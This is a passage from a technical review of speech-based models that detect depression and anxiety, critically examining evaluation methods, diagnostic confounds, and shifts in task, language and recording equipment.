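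Ganesan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *From Word Sequences to Behavioral Sequences*, measured the two abilities separately. For between-person accuracy, they averaged each person's predictions and true scores, then compared those averages across people. For within-person accuracy, they compared each person's predictions with their true scores over time, then averaged the results across people. The model predicted same-day severity of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) from 17,051 video diary transcripts by 238 people in a health program for responders to the World Trade Center attacks. The table gives correlations.

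| Tested on | All diaries pooled | Between people | Within people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later days from people in the training data | 0.655 | 0.962 | 0.297 |
| New people | 0.295 | 0.450 | 0.285 |
| Later days from new people | 0.314 | 0.468 | 0.214 |

The pooled correlation of 0.655 mostly reflects differences between people's usual scores, not changes in each person's score over time. Training on a person's earlier diaries greatly improved how well the model ranked people but barely affected how well it tracked their changes. The within-person correlation was 0.297 for people whose earlier diaries were used in training and 0.285 for new people. These figures may not be the same for depression, but the method applies to any repeated rating.

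The four voice measures that Yeh and colleagues tested on DAIC-WOZ did worse in the same project, where their within-person correlations with PTSD symptoms ranged from −0.03 to 0.04 over 5,311 days of diaries.

The inpatients who underwent sleep deprivation therapy are a better group for testing whether a model can track depression, because about half of the variation in their mood scores came from changes within patients. The data splits that Hartnagel and colleagues compared could not show whether their models tracked those changes or only recognized the patients. Calculating accuracy within each patient, as Ganesan and colleagues did, would distinguish the two. Even a good result would need careful interpretation, because staying awake for 36 hours may change patients' voices whether or not their mood improves.

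To test tracking directly, Emden and colleagues trained a separate model for each person who had at least ten diaries. Each model predicted the change in BDI score from one week to the next. The models were near chance at detecting a worsening of three or five points, and only modestly better at detecting one of seven. Emden and colleagues nevertheless suggest using such a system to flag a worsening of seven to ten points, which these results support only weakly. They describe their patients-only analysis as emphasizing changes within people, but it pools 128 patients whose usual levels of depression differ.

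Min and colleagues had more success. Their second model used changes in speech between visits to detect when a patient's Hamilton score rose from below 17 to 17 or above. Its AUC was 0.70, compared with 0.55 for age and sex. However, scores rose this way at only 24 of 212 follow-up visits. A standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.58 to 0.82 for the AUC, and the true uncertainty is greater because many patients had several visits. The other 188 visits also include people who were already above 17 and then improved. Patients who got worse are easier to distinguish from those who improved than from those who stayed the same, so the spectrum effect can inflate tests of tracking too.

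Supporting a claim about ranking requires only one recording per person, provided that the people are new to the model and have the range of severity found in the clinic. To support a claim about tracking, the model should beat a program that predicts no change since the last assessment. This test requires repeated recordings and ratings of the same people, with enough of them getting better and worse. Such data are scarce. In *Disentangling Depression from Cognitive Decline in Elderly Speech Using Concurrent Clinical Assessments* (2026), a Korean study with yearly assessments, only 18 of 89 older people moved into or out of depression.

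### Checking the case mix

An evaluator should report accuracy by severity band. On the PHQ-8, that means the share of people the model flags among those scoring 0 to 4, 5 to 9, 10 to 14, and so on. An AUC for people scoring 10 to 14 against those scoring 5 to 9 would show how well the model handles the difficult cases. Reporting several cut-offs, as Karlin and colleagues did and as Ishikawa and Duke did on PDCH, is not a substitute, because even at a cut-off of 20 the non-cases include people with no symptoms.

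If the sample includes healthy volunteers, the evaluator should also test the model on the patients alone, without retraining it. The evaluator should report this result with the standard deviation of the patients' scores and the R² that group membership alone would give.

The evaluator should then check where the controls came from. In *Depressive Mood Assessment Method Based on Emotion Level Derived from Voice*, patients talked to doctors at a Japanese hospital, while healthy people were recorded at work reading set phrases aloud, months after the last patient recording. A model could separate these groups by the speaking task. *Re-examining the robustness of voice features in predicting depression* used the same interview for both groups, but compared women with at least two episodes of depression with women with no history of mental illness. This leaves out most of the people a clinic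 would find hard to classify. New studies still use such contrasts. *The VOICE-DEP study protocol*, a plan for a Spanish-language corpus, schedules repeated recordings of patients but only one session with each healthy control.

Finally, the evaluator can estimate the AUC for a particular clinic by reweighting the results for each pair of severity bands:

expected AUC = sum over all pairs of bands of (band's share of the clinic's cases × band's share of its non-cases × AUC for that pair)

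The invented model from the start of the section would have an expected AUC of 0.65 in a clinic where 20% of cases are severe and 80% mild, and where half of the non-cases are healthy and half distressed. In a study of severe cases and healthy volunteers, its AUC would have been 0.86.

Reweighting works only if the test included people from every severity band, because a missing group can't be reweighted. It also assumes people in the same band sound alike in both places, although they may differ in age, medication or other illnesses. *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases* notes that some researchers consider test accuracy "unpredictable" because it may depend on too many factors. The reweighted estimate is therefore most useful for deciding whether a model is worth testing in the clinic and how many patients that test would need.

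## Other diagnoses, and telling anxiety apart from depression

Most depression models are trained on two groups, people with depression and people who are well. The people with depression are also more likely to take medication, sleep badly, feel exhausted and move slowly, and any of these can change how a person speaks. A model that only detects illness in general will therefore still do well at separating the two groups. Testing it across the full range of depression severity won't reveal the problem if nobody in the test has a different illness.

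Suppose a model flags 80% of depressed people, 20% of healthy people and 60% of people with other psychiatric conditions. In a study with equal numbers of depressed and healthy people, 80% of the people it flags are depressed. In a clinic where 40 of 100 patients have depression and 60 have another psychiatric condition, the model flags 32 of the 40 and 36 of the 60. Of those 68 flagged patients, 47% are depressed, not much better than the 40% the clinic would get by picking patients at random.

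To find this out before using the model, an evaluator has to compare depressed patients with patients who have other conditions. Both groups should come from the same clinics, do the same speaking task on the same equipment, and be similar in age, education and medication. The evaluator then runs the frozen model on everyone and reports the AUC for separating the two groups and the share of people flagged within each diagnosis. Everyone also needs a depression assessment, because many people with another condition are also depressed, and flagging them is not a mistake.

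Few studies include patients with different diagnoses. *Speech analysis and speech emotion recognition in mental disease*, a 2025 scoping review, found 12 empirical studies. Five covered only schizophrenia, five covered only depression, and two covered more than one diagnosis.

### Schizophrenia, bipolar disorder and PTSD

Berardi, Brosch and colleagues (2023), in *Relative importance of speech and voice features*, compared 20 German patients with major depressive disorder, 20 with a schizophrenia spectrum disorder and 20 healthy people. Each person described four pictures for three minutes each. The researchers trained a separate classifier for each pair of groups and estimated its accuracy by five-fold cross-validation.

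| Groups compared | Accuracy, linear classifier | Accuracy, cubic classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Depression and healthy | 0.736 | 0.920 |
| Schizophrenia and healthy | 0.793 | 0.947 |
| Schizophrenia and depression | 0.653 | 0.932 |

The two illnesses look as easy to tell apart as illness and health with the cubic classifier, but much harder with the linear one. A cubic classifier can combine speech measures in more complicated ways, but it can also fit the peculiarities of 40 speakers. The researchers seem to have kept each person's four recordings in the same fold, but they did not test the classifiers on new patients, so the 0.932 result needs replication.

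Depression and schizophrenia overlap on individual speech measures. Compared with healthy people, depressed patients made 16% fewer pauses per minute and had an 8% lower talking rate. For patients with schizophrenia, the differences were 17% and 10%. A depression model that relied on these two measures would flag both groups. Pitch variation, which is supposed to fall in depression, was only 1.4% lower in depressed patients but 14.5% lower in those with schizophrenia.

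The cubic classifier may also have detected medication, since 12 of the 20 patients with schizophrenia took antipsychotics, compared with one of the 20 with depression. It is unlikely to have detected current depression, because the depressed group's average Hamilton score was only 6.15, below the usual cut-off of 8 for mild depression, and the schizophrenia group's average was higher, at 8.35.

*Objective Assessment of Social Skills Using Automated Language Analysis* (Voleti, Woolridge and colleagues, 2019) also found that patients with schizophrenia or bipolar I disorder were easier to tell from healthy people than from each other. One set of language measures separated patients from healthy people with an AUC of 0.96, but separated the two disorders with an AUC of 0.83.

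Bipolar disorder is a particularly important comparison for a depression model because it includes depressive episodes. *Speech analysis for differentiating bipolar disorder and major depressive disorder* reports a risk of more than 40% that clinicians will mistake bipolar disorder for major depressive disorder when they see the patient in a depressive phase. *Differentiation between bipolar versus unipolar depression by AI‐based multimodal behavioral analysis*, from September 2026, suits this comparison because all 91 of its patients were in a depressive episode. Of these, 42 had bipolar disorder. The model identified bipolar disorder with an AUC of 0.76, a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 67%.

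That result is weak evidence about speech, because only three of the model's 12 inputs came from the voice. The others were eight measures of the face and eyes and a score for autistic traits. The test was also very small. The researchers held out a quarter of the patients for it, and the published percentages match correct classification of 10 of 11 bipolar patients and 8 of 12 others. With only 11 bipolar patients, the 95% confidence interval for the sensitivity runs from about 59% to nearly 100%.

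*Machine Learning Classification of Bipolar Disorder Across Mood States*, from November 2026, gives the clearest sign that a model can detect a disorder without detecting the current mood. Its model separated 61 bipolar patients from 99 healthy people with an AUC of 0.916. Comparing patients in each mood state with the healthy group gave AUCs from 0.805 for depressed patients to 0.874 for those in remission. Separating depressed patients from those in remission was harder, with an AUC of 0.760. A model trained to tell patients from healthy people could therefore give a high score to someone in remission if a clinic used it to look for relapse. The difference that remains in remission might come from the illness or from long-term medication.

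Yeh and colleagues also tested whether the four voice measures they had used on DAIC-WOZ correlated with each responder's average PTSD symptom severity in a group of 213 World Trade Center responders. The largest correlation, 0.15 for mean pitch, was not significant after correction for testing four measures, and the researchers could not rule out that it came from the difference between men's and women's voices. These four measures had also shown almost no relation to depression, so they are unlikely to separate the two conditions. A direct test would need people with depression and people with PTSD in the same study.

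### Depression in people with multiple sclerosis

Some physical illnesses change speech directly. Multiple sclerosis (MS) can make it slow and harsh, with distorted vowels and breaks in pitch, and some of these changes resemble those in depression. A depression model might therefore wrongly label people as depressed because of their MS. This matters because about half of people with MS do become depressed at some point.

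*Speech-Based Depressive Mood Detection in the Presence of Multiple Sclerosis* (Gonzalez-Machorro, Reichel and colleagues, 2025) trained models on 135 English speakers from DAIC-WOZ and tested them on 50 German-speaking patients with MS in Switzerland. The patients described the day's weather and recalled a memory prompted by the word "grass". The best model used embeddings from a speech encoder trained to recognize emotion. Its unweighted average recall, also called balanced accuracy, was 66% (95% confidence interval 54% to 80%). Guessing gives 50%.

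The 66% seems to describe mostly people without MS. The researchers tested the models on the 50 patients together with 44 people from the DAIC-WOZ test set. The reported sensitivity of 41% and specificity of 91% match correctly classifying 7 of 17 cases and 70 of 77 non-cases in this combined group. Of the 17 cases, 13 came from DAIC-WOZ and only four had MS, so the model could have detected anywhere from none to all four of the depressed MS patients.

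Another version used only a measure of how positive the voice sounds, and raised the average recall to 74%. It caught all 13 cases of depression in the DAIC-WOZ test set alone, and 13 of 17 in the combined group. If both tests used the same trained model, as the paper implies, it missed every depressed patient with MS. That is uncertain, because some of the paper's other results could not have come from a single model used in both tests. Still, the possibility is a good reason not to cite the 74% as evidence that the method works in MS.

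Even with separate results for the MS patients, we could not tell whether language or disease caused a drop in accuracy, because all the German speakers in the test had MS and none of the English speakers was recruited for having it. The groups also differed in speaking task, recording equipment and questionnaire (the BDI-II for the patients and the PHQ-8 for DAIC-WOZ). Gonzalez-Machorro and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of language, recording conditions and MS. They also mention fatigue, cognitive decline and antidepressants as possible influences on the patients' speech.

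The patients had little disability, so many may not have had the speech problems that prompted the study. A model that works for them could still fail for people with more advanced MS.

The Swiss collection also includes 20 people without MS, whom the researchers left out. Comparing how often the model flags non-depressed people with and without MS would give a first estimate of the disease's effect while holding language constant. Measuring how well the model detects depression in people with MS would require many more than four depressed patients.

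### Studies of anxiety

The largest baseline for generalized anxiety comes from three papers on the same 2,000 people, whom University of Toronto researchers recruited online. Participants filled in the GAD-7 and then spoke to a camera for five minutes about why they should get their dream job, a task designed to cause moderate stress. The first paper, *Acoustic and Linguistic Features of Impromptu Speech and Their Association With Anxiety* (Teferra, Borwein and colleagues, 2022), found that more anxious people spoke less and used more negative words, but the correlations were only about 0.1.

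The second paper, *Screening for Generalized Anxiety Disorder From Acoustic and Linguistic Features* (Teferra, Borwein and colleagues, 2022), used these measures to identify people who scored 10 or more on the GAD-7. Among 1,744 people with usable recordings, the AUC was 0.59 from speech alone and 0.64 with age, sex and income added. Almost all of the improvement came from age. The abstract gives slightly lower figures, 0.57 and 0.62, but even these may be too high, because the researchers chose the candidate measures by their correlation with anxiety in the same people, including those in the test folds.

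The third paper, *Predicting Generalized Anxiety Disorder From Impromptu Speech Transcripts* (Teferra and Rose, 2023), replaced word counts with a Longformer that reads whole transcripts, and the AUC rose from 0.58 to 0.64. With about 248 people in the test set, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.64 is roughly 0.57 to 0.71, so the improvement is uncertain. When silent pauses strongly influenced the Longformer's prediction, they lowered the anxiety rating about 80% of the time. Long pauses are a recognized sign of depression, so pauses might help to tell the two conditions apart, but the paper did not test this.

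*Cross-sectional and longitudinal associations between anxiety and acoustic-prosodic markers in adolescents* (Ciampelli, de Boer and colleagues, 2025) reported much higher accuracy for social anxiety. The 581 Dutch participants were about 16 when they were recorded talking about themselves for six minutes in front of a camera and a critical-looking research assistant, and about 19 when they had a diagnostic interview. The researchers trained models on the recordings to separate those with an anxiety disorder from matched people without one.

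| Diagnosis | Boys, AUC | Girls, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Social anxiety disorder | 0.85 (44 people) | 0.74 (64 people) |
| Any anxiety disorder | 0.73 (84 people) | 0.67 (162 people) |

A task that involves being judged may well bring out social anxiety more than other kinds. But the result of 0.85 comes from only 44 boys, 22 with the disorder and 22 without, and its 95% confidence interval is about 0.73 to 0.97. The researchers also used cross-validation to select the most useful speech measures, and do not say whether they excluded the test folds from that selection.

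Ciampelli and colleagues conclude that speech can identify social anxiety disorder in boys three years in advance. The data do not support this, because the interview asked whether participants had ever had a disorder, and some may already have had the disorder when they were recorded. The researchers note this limitation and point to a second analysis, which predicted anxiety severity at 19 after accounting for severity at 16. For girls, adding 22 speech measures, which a program picked from a list of 55, explained another 10.9% of the variation. But 22 columns of random numbers would explain about 6% on average, and more if a program had picked the best ones from 55.

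Short-lived anxiety also has only a small effect on the voice. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *How Anxiety State Influences Speech Parameters*, recorded 316 Chinese students during an oral exam in English, so they measured exam nerves rather than an anxiety disorder. Students who felt more anxious had slightly higher pitch and slightly less jitter, by about 0.23 standard deviations each. A program using either measure alone would have an AUC of about 0.56.

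The most useful newer data come from about 200 people starting psychiatric care, because the same recordings have labels for several conditions. Lyberatos, Dervakos and colleagues trained a separate model for each questionnaire with the same method (*Exploration of Perceptual Speech Features for Clinical Decision-Support in Mental Health Care*, 2026). The AUC was 0.63 for a PHQ-9 score of 15 or more, 0.59 for a GAD-7 score of 10 or more, and 0.67 for a high score on an attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) questionnaire.

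The share of negative language differed most clearly between people with and without depression, and also between people with and without anxiety. After correction, this difference remained significant for depression, but no speech measure remained significant for anxiety. People with high ADHD scores differed mainly in other ways, such as how often they repeated words and switched tense. This suggests that speech can distinguish some conditions from each other, though perhaps not depression from anxiety. To test that, the researchers would have to run each model on people who have one of the other conditions but not the one the model is meant to detect.

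None of these anxiety models was tested on an external cohort. The Toronto researchers tested theirs on parts of their own sample, while Ciampelli et al. and Lyberatos et al. cross-validated within each dataset. The studies also did not control for depression, which often accompanies anxiety, so some of the models' accuracy may come from detecting depression.

### Two scores that are almost identical

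Kintsugi's DAM gives separate scores for depression and anxiety. Abramenko, Stein and Vaz (2026), in *Voice Biomarkers for Depression and Anxiety*, tested it on 5,353 people whose recordings they had not used in training. The average AUC over several cut-offs was 0.788 for depression and 0.781 for anxiety, far better than the Toronto results.

In practice, the model doesn't distinguish anxiety from depression. Its scores for the two had a correlation of 0.999 in the test set, compared with 0.846 for the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 totals. If we pick two people at random, the two questionnaires rank them in the same order of severity about 85% of the time, ignoring ties, while the model's two scores do so about 98.5% of the time.

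One score can have a good AUC for both conditions because the conditions overlap so much. Suppose that the model's score and the questionnaire total both follow bell curves, and that everyone above the median on the questionnaire counts as a case. If the correlation between the score and the total is r, then:

AUC = ½ + (2 ÷ π) × arcsin(r ÷ √2)

A good AUC for anxiety is not evidence that a model measures anxiety, because a model that detects only depression can have one too. An AUC of 0.788 for depression corresponds to r = 0.62. If the score responded only to depression, its correlation with the GAD-7 would be 0.62 × 0.846 = 0.52, and its AUC for anxiety would be 0.74, higher than that of any of the Toronto models. By the same formula, the PHQ-9 total would have an AUC of about 0.91 for anxiety, although it contains no question about worry.

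DAM's actual AUC for anxiety is 0.781, which is higher than the calculated 0.74 and nearly equal to its AUC for depression. This suggests that the score reflects what the two questionnaires share, perhaps general distress, rather than depression alone. The calculation is rough because many people score close to zero and the cut-offs for the two conditions differ.

Abramenko and colleagues say it is an open question why the depression and anxiety scores correlate almost perfectly. The model's design could explain it. DAM first reduces a recording to a single set of 64 numbers, and two small networks then use that same set to produce the two scores. The developers also decided when to stop training based only on accuracy for depression, so they might have missed a point at which the scores were less closely correlated.

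Another possible reason is that short recordings contain too little information to separate the conditions. PHQ-9 and GAD-7 answers differ in many details that a model cannot predict from a minute of talk about a favorite sport. If the recording reveals only general distress, the best prediction of either total depends on distress alone, and the two predictions will be almost perfectly correlated whatever the network's architecture.

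The developers could test this by training a model to predict the difference between a person's GAD-7 and PHQ-9 totals, after putting both on the same scale. If the model did better than chance on people it wasn't trained on, the recordings would contain information for telling anxiety apart from depression that DAM does not use.

To test whether an existing model measures anxiety, the evaluator needs people who are high on one condition and low on the other:

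1. Give everyone both questionnaires, or preferably a diagnostic interview that covers both conditions.
2. Select people with clear anxiety and little depression, and people with clear depression and little anxiety.
3. Calculate how often the anxiety score ranks a person from the anxious group above a person from the depressed group. This AUC should be well above 0.5.
4. Do the same with the depression score. It should usually rank the depressed person higher, so this AUC should be well below 0.5.

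DAM would almost certainly fail, because its two scores put people in nearly the same order. If the anxiety score ranked the anxious person higher 60% of the time, the depression score would also do so about 60% of the time, when it should do so less than half the time. Kintsugi's test set already has the data for a first test. With a correlation of 0.846, about 9% of the people in it, or nearly 500, should be above the median for anxiety and below it for depression, and about as many should be the reverse. Fewer would have a large gap between their scores.

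Patients with only depression sometimes speak differently from those with only anxiety. Sonnenschein and colleagues studied therapy sessions with 85 patients who had depression, anxiety or both. According to Teferra and Rose's summary of the study, patients with only depression used more sad words than those with only anxiety, who used more anxiety-related words. Such words may be rare outside therapy, however. An evaluator should also include people with both conditions, as this study did, because they are common in clinics and should score high for both depression and anxiety.

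### Whether a general distress score is enough

It is reasonable for a screening tool not to distinguish depression from anxiety if the next step is the same for both, since the two often occur together and a clinician would assess anyone the tool flagged. In that case, the developer should call the output a distress score and report its AUC for people with either condition against people with neither.

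Showing the same result as two scores can mislead a clinician. When a patient scores high on both depression and anxiety, the scores appear to support each other, but the second adds almost nothing to the first. A score that reflects general distress is also likely to miss people who have only one of the conditions, because someone with severe worry and little depression may have only a moderate level of overall distress.

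The defense also doesn't apply to decisions that depend on the diagnosis. A distress score gives a clinician no reason to suspect bipolar disorder rather than major depression, and it cannot show whether a treatment reduced a patient's worry or their low mood. A service that needs to know which condition a person has would do better to use the PHQ-9 and GAD-7, which give separate totals.

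## Changes of speaking task, language and recording equipment

In an early test, some depression models transferred even though the speaking task, language, microphone and patients all changed at once. Mitra, Shriberg and colleagues (2015), in *Cross-corpus depression prediction from speech*, trained models on German recordings from a research competition and tested them on recordings of patients talking to a clinician, made at hospital admission for suicide risk and again at discharge. Some of the models' scores correlated with the patients' Hamilton scores and with whether the recording was made at admission or discharge.

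The models were not trained on the hospital's labels, but the labels were used to identify which models had worked, so the result is weaker evidence than a success by one model chosen in advance. The best features and types of model also differed between read and spontaneous speech. Later studies have looked more closely at task, language and equipment, but few held everything else constant.

### How the speaking task changes the signal

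| Task | What shapes the speech | Measures most likely to shift |
|---|---|---|
| Reading aloud | The text fixes the words and many of the pauses | Speaking rate, pauses and pitch range, which also depend on reading skill |
| Telling a story | The speaker chooses the words, the length and how much emotion to show | Length, pauses for planning, pitch and loudness |
| Clinical interview | The questions set the topic, and the interviewer can encourage or interrupt | Turn length, delay before answering, words about symptoms |
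| Talking to a machine | Prompts follow a program, and software may decide when a turn is over | Turn length, silence at the ends of turns, how much people disclose |

Spectral coefficients also change with the task because they depend on which speech sounds a person makes, and those sounds differ more between people telling their own stories than between people reading the same passage. Jitter and shimmer are hard to interpret in any of these tasks because people change their pitch and loudness on purpose in ordinary speech. Both measures work best on a single held vowel. *Influence of recording instrumentation on measurements of voice in sentence contexts* (2025) rejects them as invalid for continuous speech.

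### An interview, a chatbot and a reading passage

*Speech-based Clinical Depression Screening* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest comparison of tasks. The researchers recorded 270 people in Beijing, of whom 152 were outpatients with depression and 118 were healthy volunteers. Each person had a psychiatric interview, talked to a chatbot that asked about symptoms from the Hamilton scale, and read a neutral passage aloud. The researchers trained a separate model for each task, using five ten-second clips per person, and no one's recordings appeared in both the training and test sets.

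| Task | Average speech, patients | Average speech, healthy people | Accuracy, speech encoder | Accuracy, eGeMAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric interview | 243 seconds | 72 seconds | 91.5% | 77.6% |
| Chatbot | 303 seconds | 103 seconds | 94.1% | 79.2% |
| Reading | 53 seconds | 60 seconds | 84.1% | 72.4% |

Reading gave the lowest accuracy with these two feature sets and two others. The chatbot model classified seven more people correctly than the interview model, so the two performed about equally well on this sample.

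Conversation may have an advantage over reading partly because of the questions asked. Patients spoke about three times as long as healthy people in both conversations, presumably because they had more symptoms to describe. Cutting clips of equal length hides this difference, but a patient's clip may still come from a long account of symptoms, while a healthy person's may contain several short denials. The psychiatric interview was also used to confirm the diagnosis, which adds the criterion contamination that Li and colleagues described.

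The reading result is better evidence about the voice itself, because everyone read from the same passage. It is still imperfect, because some patients grew tired and stopped early, so the patients' recordings probably include the end of the passage less often.

Chen and colleagues conclude that talking to a chatbot works as well as a psychiatric interview, but this applies only to models trained and tested on the same task. They did not test whether a model trained on interviews still works on chatbot recordings, which a clinic would want to know if it replaced its interviewer with a chatbot. They could test this with their existing data by training on the interviews of four-fifths of the participants and testing on the chatbot recordings of the rest.

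### Acoustic models also pick up words

A model that receives only sound can still respond to what people say, because a speech encoder's embeddings reflect the speech sounds that make up the words. In *Synthetic Speech, Real Signal*, Polle, Parsons and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters by using voice cloning, in which a program imitates a person's voice and speaks any text. The team, mostly from the British company thymia, used recordings of English speakers who read a paragraph, answered a question about their mood and talked about their weekend. They made two cloned copies of each recording, one repeating the speaker's own words and one using the same passage for everyone.

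Training and testing the acoustic model on voice-cloned copies of answers to the mood question lowered the AUC by a median of 1.5 percentage points when the copies kept the original words, and by 10.4 points when they used the fixed passage instead. For paragraph reading, where the words were nearly the same in both copies, the loss was about 2.1 points either way. Much of the information the acoustic model used in the mood answers therefore seems to have come from the words. However, the cloning programs imitated accents less well when the text differed from the original, so some of the loss may come from poorer imitation.

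Part of the speech encoder's accuracy in the Beijing conversations may therefore come from talk about symptoms. But the encoder also beat eGeMAPS by about 12 points on the reading task, where the words could not help much, so it must also pick up something other than the words.

### Which question to ask

The choice of question matters even within one speaking task. In *Interpretable Topic Modeling of Spontaneous Speech in Depression Using Large Language Models*, Cortal, Guessoum and colleagues grouped transcripts by meaning and tested whether questionnaire scores differed between the groups. In a French sample of 1,338 people, group membership accounted for 19% of the variation in PHQ-9 scores. A question about current feelings and sleep gave the strongest associations with symptoms, while questions about past or future events accounted for at most 5% of the variation. The same people answered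 the different questions, so differences between samples cannot easily explain this gap.

When people answered a neutral question by describing their last 24 hours, the groups were strongly related to age, which suggests that a text model trained on such answers could use age as a shortcut.

Gómez-Zaragozá, Marín-Morales and colleagues (2025), in *Speech and Text Foundation Models for Depression Detection*, compared English interviews from an extended version of DAIC with casual talks in Spanish. Text models reached an F1 of 0.70 on the interviews but only 0.45 on the casual talks, while speech models scored about 0.60 on both. Combining sound and text gave 0.75 on the interviews and 0.69 on the talks. These results fit the idea that text models need questions about symptoms more than acoustic models do. But the two corpora also differ in language and speakers, and each was scored separately,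 so the results don't show how well a model trained on one would work on the other.

Emotional questions may make depression slightly easier to detect from speech. In *Validating Computational Markers of Depressive Behavior*, Tao, Li and colleagues (2026) combined reading by the 52 people in MODMA with their answers to positive, neutral or negative questions. The average F1 was 84.4% with positive questions, 85.0% with negative ones and 82.1% with neutral ones. They conclude that the strength of an emotion matters more than whether it is pleasant.

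The evidence for that is thin. The accuracies differ by about 2.5 percentage points, or slightly more than one person out of 52. The very small P values come from comparing 50 training runs on the same people, so they rule out chance in the network's starting weights as the cause of the difference, but not chance in who took part. The researchers also did not measure how strongly the participants felt any emotion.

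### Moving a model to another language

A change of language affects acoustic measures as well as the transcript. Mandarin uses pitch to distinguish words, so speakers have less freedom to vary it with mood, and a model that treats flat pitch as a sign of depression in English may give Mandarin speakers inaccurate ratings. Some measures, such as speech rate, could transfer better. Tao and colleagues cite a study in which slower speech was associated with more severe depression in English, Spanish and Dutch.

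Many papers described as cross-lingual adapt the model using recordings or labels from the new language, rather than testing a frozen model.

Tao and colleagues took a network design first built for Italian speech and trained it from scratch on Mandarin recordings with Mandarin labels. Its success suggests that the design works in both languages, but it does not show that the model trained on Italian can recognize depression in Chinese speakers. The headline F1 of 89.6% is the best of the 50 runs, not the average.

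In *Layer-wise Cross-Lingual Depression Detection from Speech*, Pattanayak, Kango and colleagues (2026) tested models trained only on English speech from E-DAIC. The models used embeddings from several layers of WavLM, a speech encoder also trained on English. On ten people from MODMA, five of them depressed, two linear classifiers classified all ten people as healthy. The team's own network identified one of the five depressed people. A third type of classifier identified three but also flagged three of the five healthy people.

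The test was almost certain to show what looks like a complete failure of transfer, since even a logistic regression trained on Mandarin had an AUC of only 0.54 on the same ten people. The larger version of WavLM did better in English and worse in Mandarin. The researchers treat this as a robust finding, but its confidence intervals are far too narrow for ten people, probably because the calculation treats thousands of overlapping three-second segments as independent.

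The team then added labelled Mandarin recordings to the training data. Their method, contrastive alignment, moves the embeddings of depressed English and Mandarin speakers closer together and does the same for healthy speakers. When they tested on each of the 52 people in turn, it reached an F1 of 0.640 for the depressed class. Labelling everyone as depressed would score 0.613, and a simple linear classifier scored 0.762. So the alignment did not help much, even with labels from the target language.

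Another approach aligns the measurements without needing to know who is depressed. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A cross-linguistic depression detection method based on speech data*, applied this idea to DAIC-WOZ and MODMA. A covariance describes how two measurements vary together, such as whether louder speech is also higher in pitch. Covariance alignment usually adds a penalty to the training error:

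alignment penalty = sum of squared differences between the two languages' covariances ÷ (4 × number of features²)

The encoder then learns features that vary together in the same way in both languages. The penalty needs recordings from the new language but not labels. But covariances also depend on the proportion of people who are depressed. Cases make up about 30% of DAIC-WOZ and 44% of MODMA, so forcing their covariances to match can remove differences due to depression along with those due to language.

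Qin and colleagues report 81.1% accuracy on the Chinese data, on average 21.9% better than models trained only on English. But according to Pattanayak and colleagues, Qin's team split the data by sample rather than by person. When Pattanayak and colleagues split their own Mandarin data this way, F1 rose from 0.628 to 0.856. The 81.1% is therefore not good evidence of accuracy on new Chinese speakers.

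Polle and colleagues ran the most informative test of language, because their English and Japanese speakers did the same three speaking tasks and answered the same questionnaires. They trained a classifier on 10,000 English speakers, without any Japanese data, and applied it to Japanese speakers. They also translated the English transcripts into Japanese, used voice cloning to produce Japanese speech that imitated the original speakers, and trained on that speech.

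| Training data | Depression, AUC | Anxiety, AUC | Depression, AUC, reading only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real English | 0.593 | 0.578 | 0.594 |
| English cloned into Japanese, range over four programs | 0.614–0.626 | 0.605–0.618 | 0.604–0.617 |
| Real Japanese | 0.654 | 0.664 | 0.648 |

The English model did slightly better than chance, and training on about 4,000 Japanese speakers did better still. Adding English speakers beyond about 2,500 brought no consistent gain, so a shortage of English data was not the problem. The best cloned data closed roughly half of the gap between English and Japanese training without any real Japanese recordings.

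The six-point gap for depression cannot be attributed to language alone, because the Japanese speakers were older (51 on average, compared with 37 for the English speakers) and came from a different online panel. The Japanese model had the advantage of training on the same panel as the test speakers, as well as the same language. Reading alone was about as accurate as all three tasks together, unlike in Beijing, perhaps because nobody in this study had a long interview about symptoms.

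This table lists what each study used from the new language before testing.

| Study | Recordings from the new language | Labels from the new language | Type of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitra and colleagues | No | Only to see which models worked | Unadapted, several models |
| Tao and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Retraining |
| Pattanayak and colleagues, English only | No | No | Unadapted |
| Pattanayak and colleagues, both languages | Yes | Yes | Adaptation |
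| Qin and colleagues | Yes | Not needed for the alignment | Adaptation |
| Polle and colleagues, real English | No | No | Unadapted |
| Polle and colleagues, cloned speech | Synthetic only | No | Adaptation |
| Cortal and colleagues | Yes | Not used to form the groups | Separate analysis of each sample |

### What microphones and rooms do to the measurements

A microphone makes some frequencies louder and others quieter, by roughly fixed factors. Spectral coefficients are based on the logarithm of the energy at each frequency, which turns multiplication into addition:

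recorded coefficient ≈ voice coefficient + microphone constant

Changing the microphone shifts everyone's coefficients by about the same amount. Subtracting each recording's own average removes this shift and needs no data from other patients, so it can be part of a frozen model. However, it also removes the speaker's average tone, which may itself be a sign of depression.

Noise and echo are harder to correct. Background noise adds energy to the recording, which changes soft sounds and pauses more than loud vowels. Echo makes each sound run into the next and fills short pauses.

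Mitra, Tsiartas and Shriberg (2016), in *Noise and reverberation effects on depression detection from speech*, added noise and echo to existing recordings, which kept the speakers and their speech the same. Predictions based on standard spectral coefficients became much worse when training and test conditions differed. Predictions based on features designed to resist noise worsened far less, and the effect seemed smaller for spontaneous speech than for reading. This is the most direct evidence here that recording conditions alone can make a depression model much less accurate.

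Adding noise to a recording cannot reproduce the way people change their speech in a noisy room. *Low-cost contact microphones for bedside voice assessment* (2026) compared an accelerometer, two cheap contact microphones and a headset. Average speaking pitch rose from 188.1 Hz in quiet to 196.8 Hz with hospital noise on the accelerometer, and from 188.3 Hz to 198.1 Hz on the headset. An accelerometer responds to vibrations of the body and hardly at all to sound in the air, so the speakers probably did raise their pitch.

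The devices gave similar measurements of pitch but not of shimmer, the balance between low and high frequencies, or the harmonics-to-noise ratio, which compares the regular part of the voice with the rest. Their measurements also differed more for breathy voices than for normal ones. If depressed people in a study have breathier voices than the controls, a new microphone could shift the two groups' measurements by different amounts. Equipment might have contributed in this way to the shimmer reversal between Aachen and Oldenburg.

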